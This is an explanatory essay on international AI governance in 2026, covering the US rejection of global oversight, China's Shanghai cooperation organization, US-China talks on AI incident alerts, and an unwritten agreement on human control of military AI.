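The US government has ruled out anything like international approval of AI training runs. On 23 September 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. He supported international dialogue but said it must not drift towards global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He argued that elected representatives should make the rules for their own people. This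 is a serious objection to dual approval, because American voters could not remove foreign reviewers who stopped an American training run.

The US government's alternative is a voluntary accord with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Other governments have no say in the accord, so a rival state cannot deny approval for political reasons, but it also gets no assurance.

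China is more open to international institutions. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and called for more cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Neither country signed a joint call by twenty countries and the EU to keep AI under human control.

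On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). They include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China describes the organisation's purpose as international cooperation and global governance, a much smaller commitment than letting foreigners refuse a Chinese training run. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way for Beijing to write the rules. The organisation could also attract poorer countries that want access to AI and have little influence over American companies.

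People can support international oversight of AI without supporting a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI figures rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen, said "development is paramount", though he would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals.

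The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The United States had proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for incidents and another round of talks. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

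In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An unwritten promise is easy to make because neither side has to open a data centre to inspectors or accept anyone else's decision.

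It is unclear whether the next AI dialogue took place on time. Bessent had said it would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, but in early December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Gong wants the two governments to start by agreeing what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.
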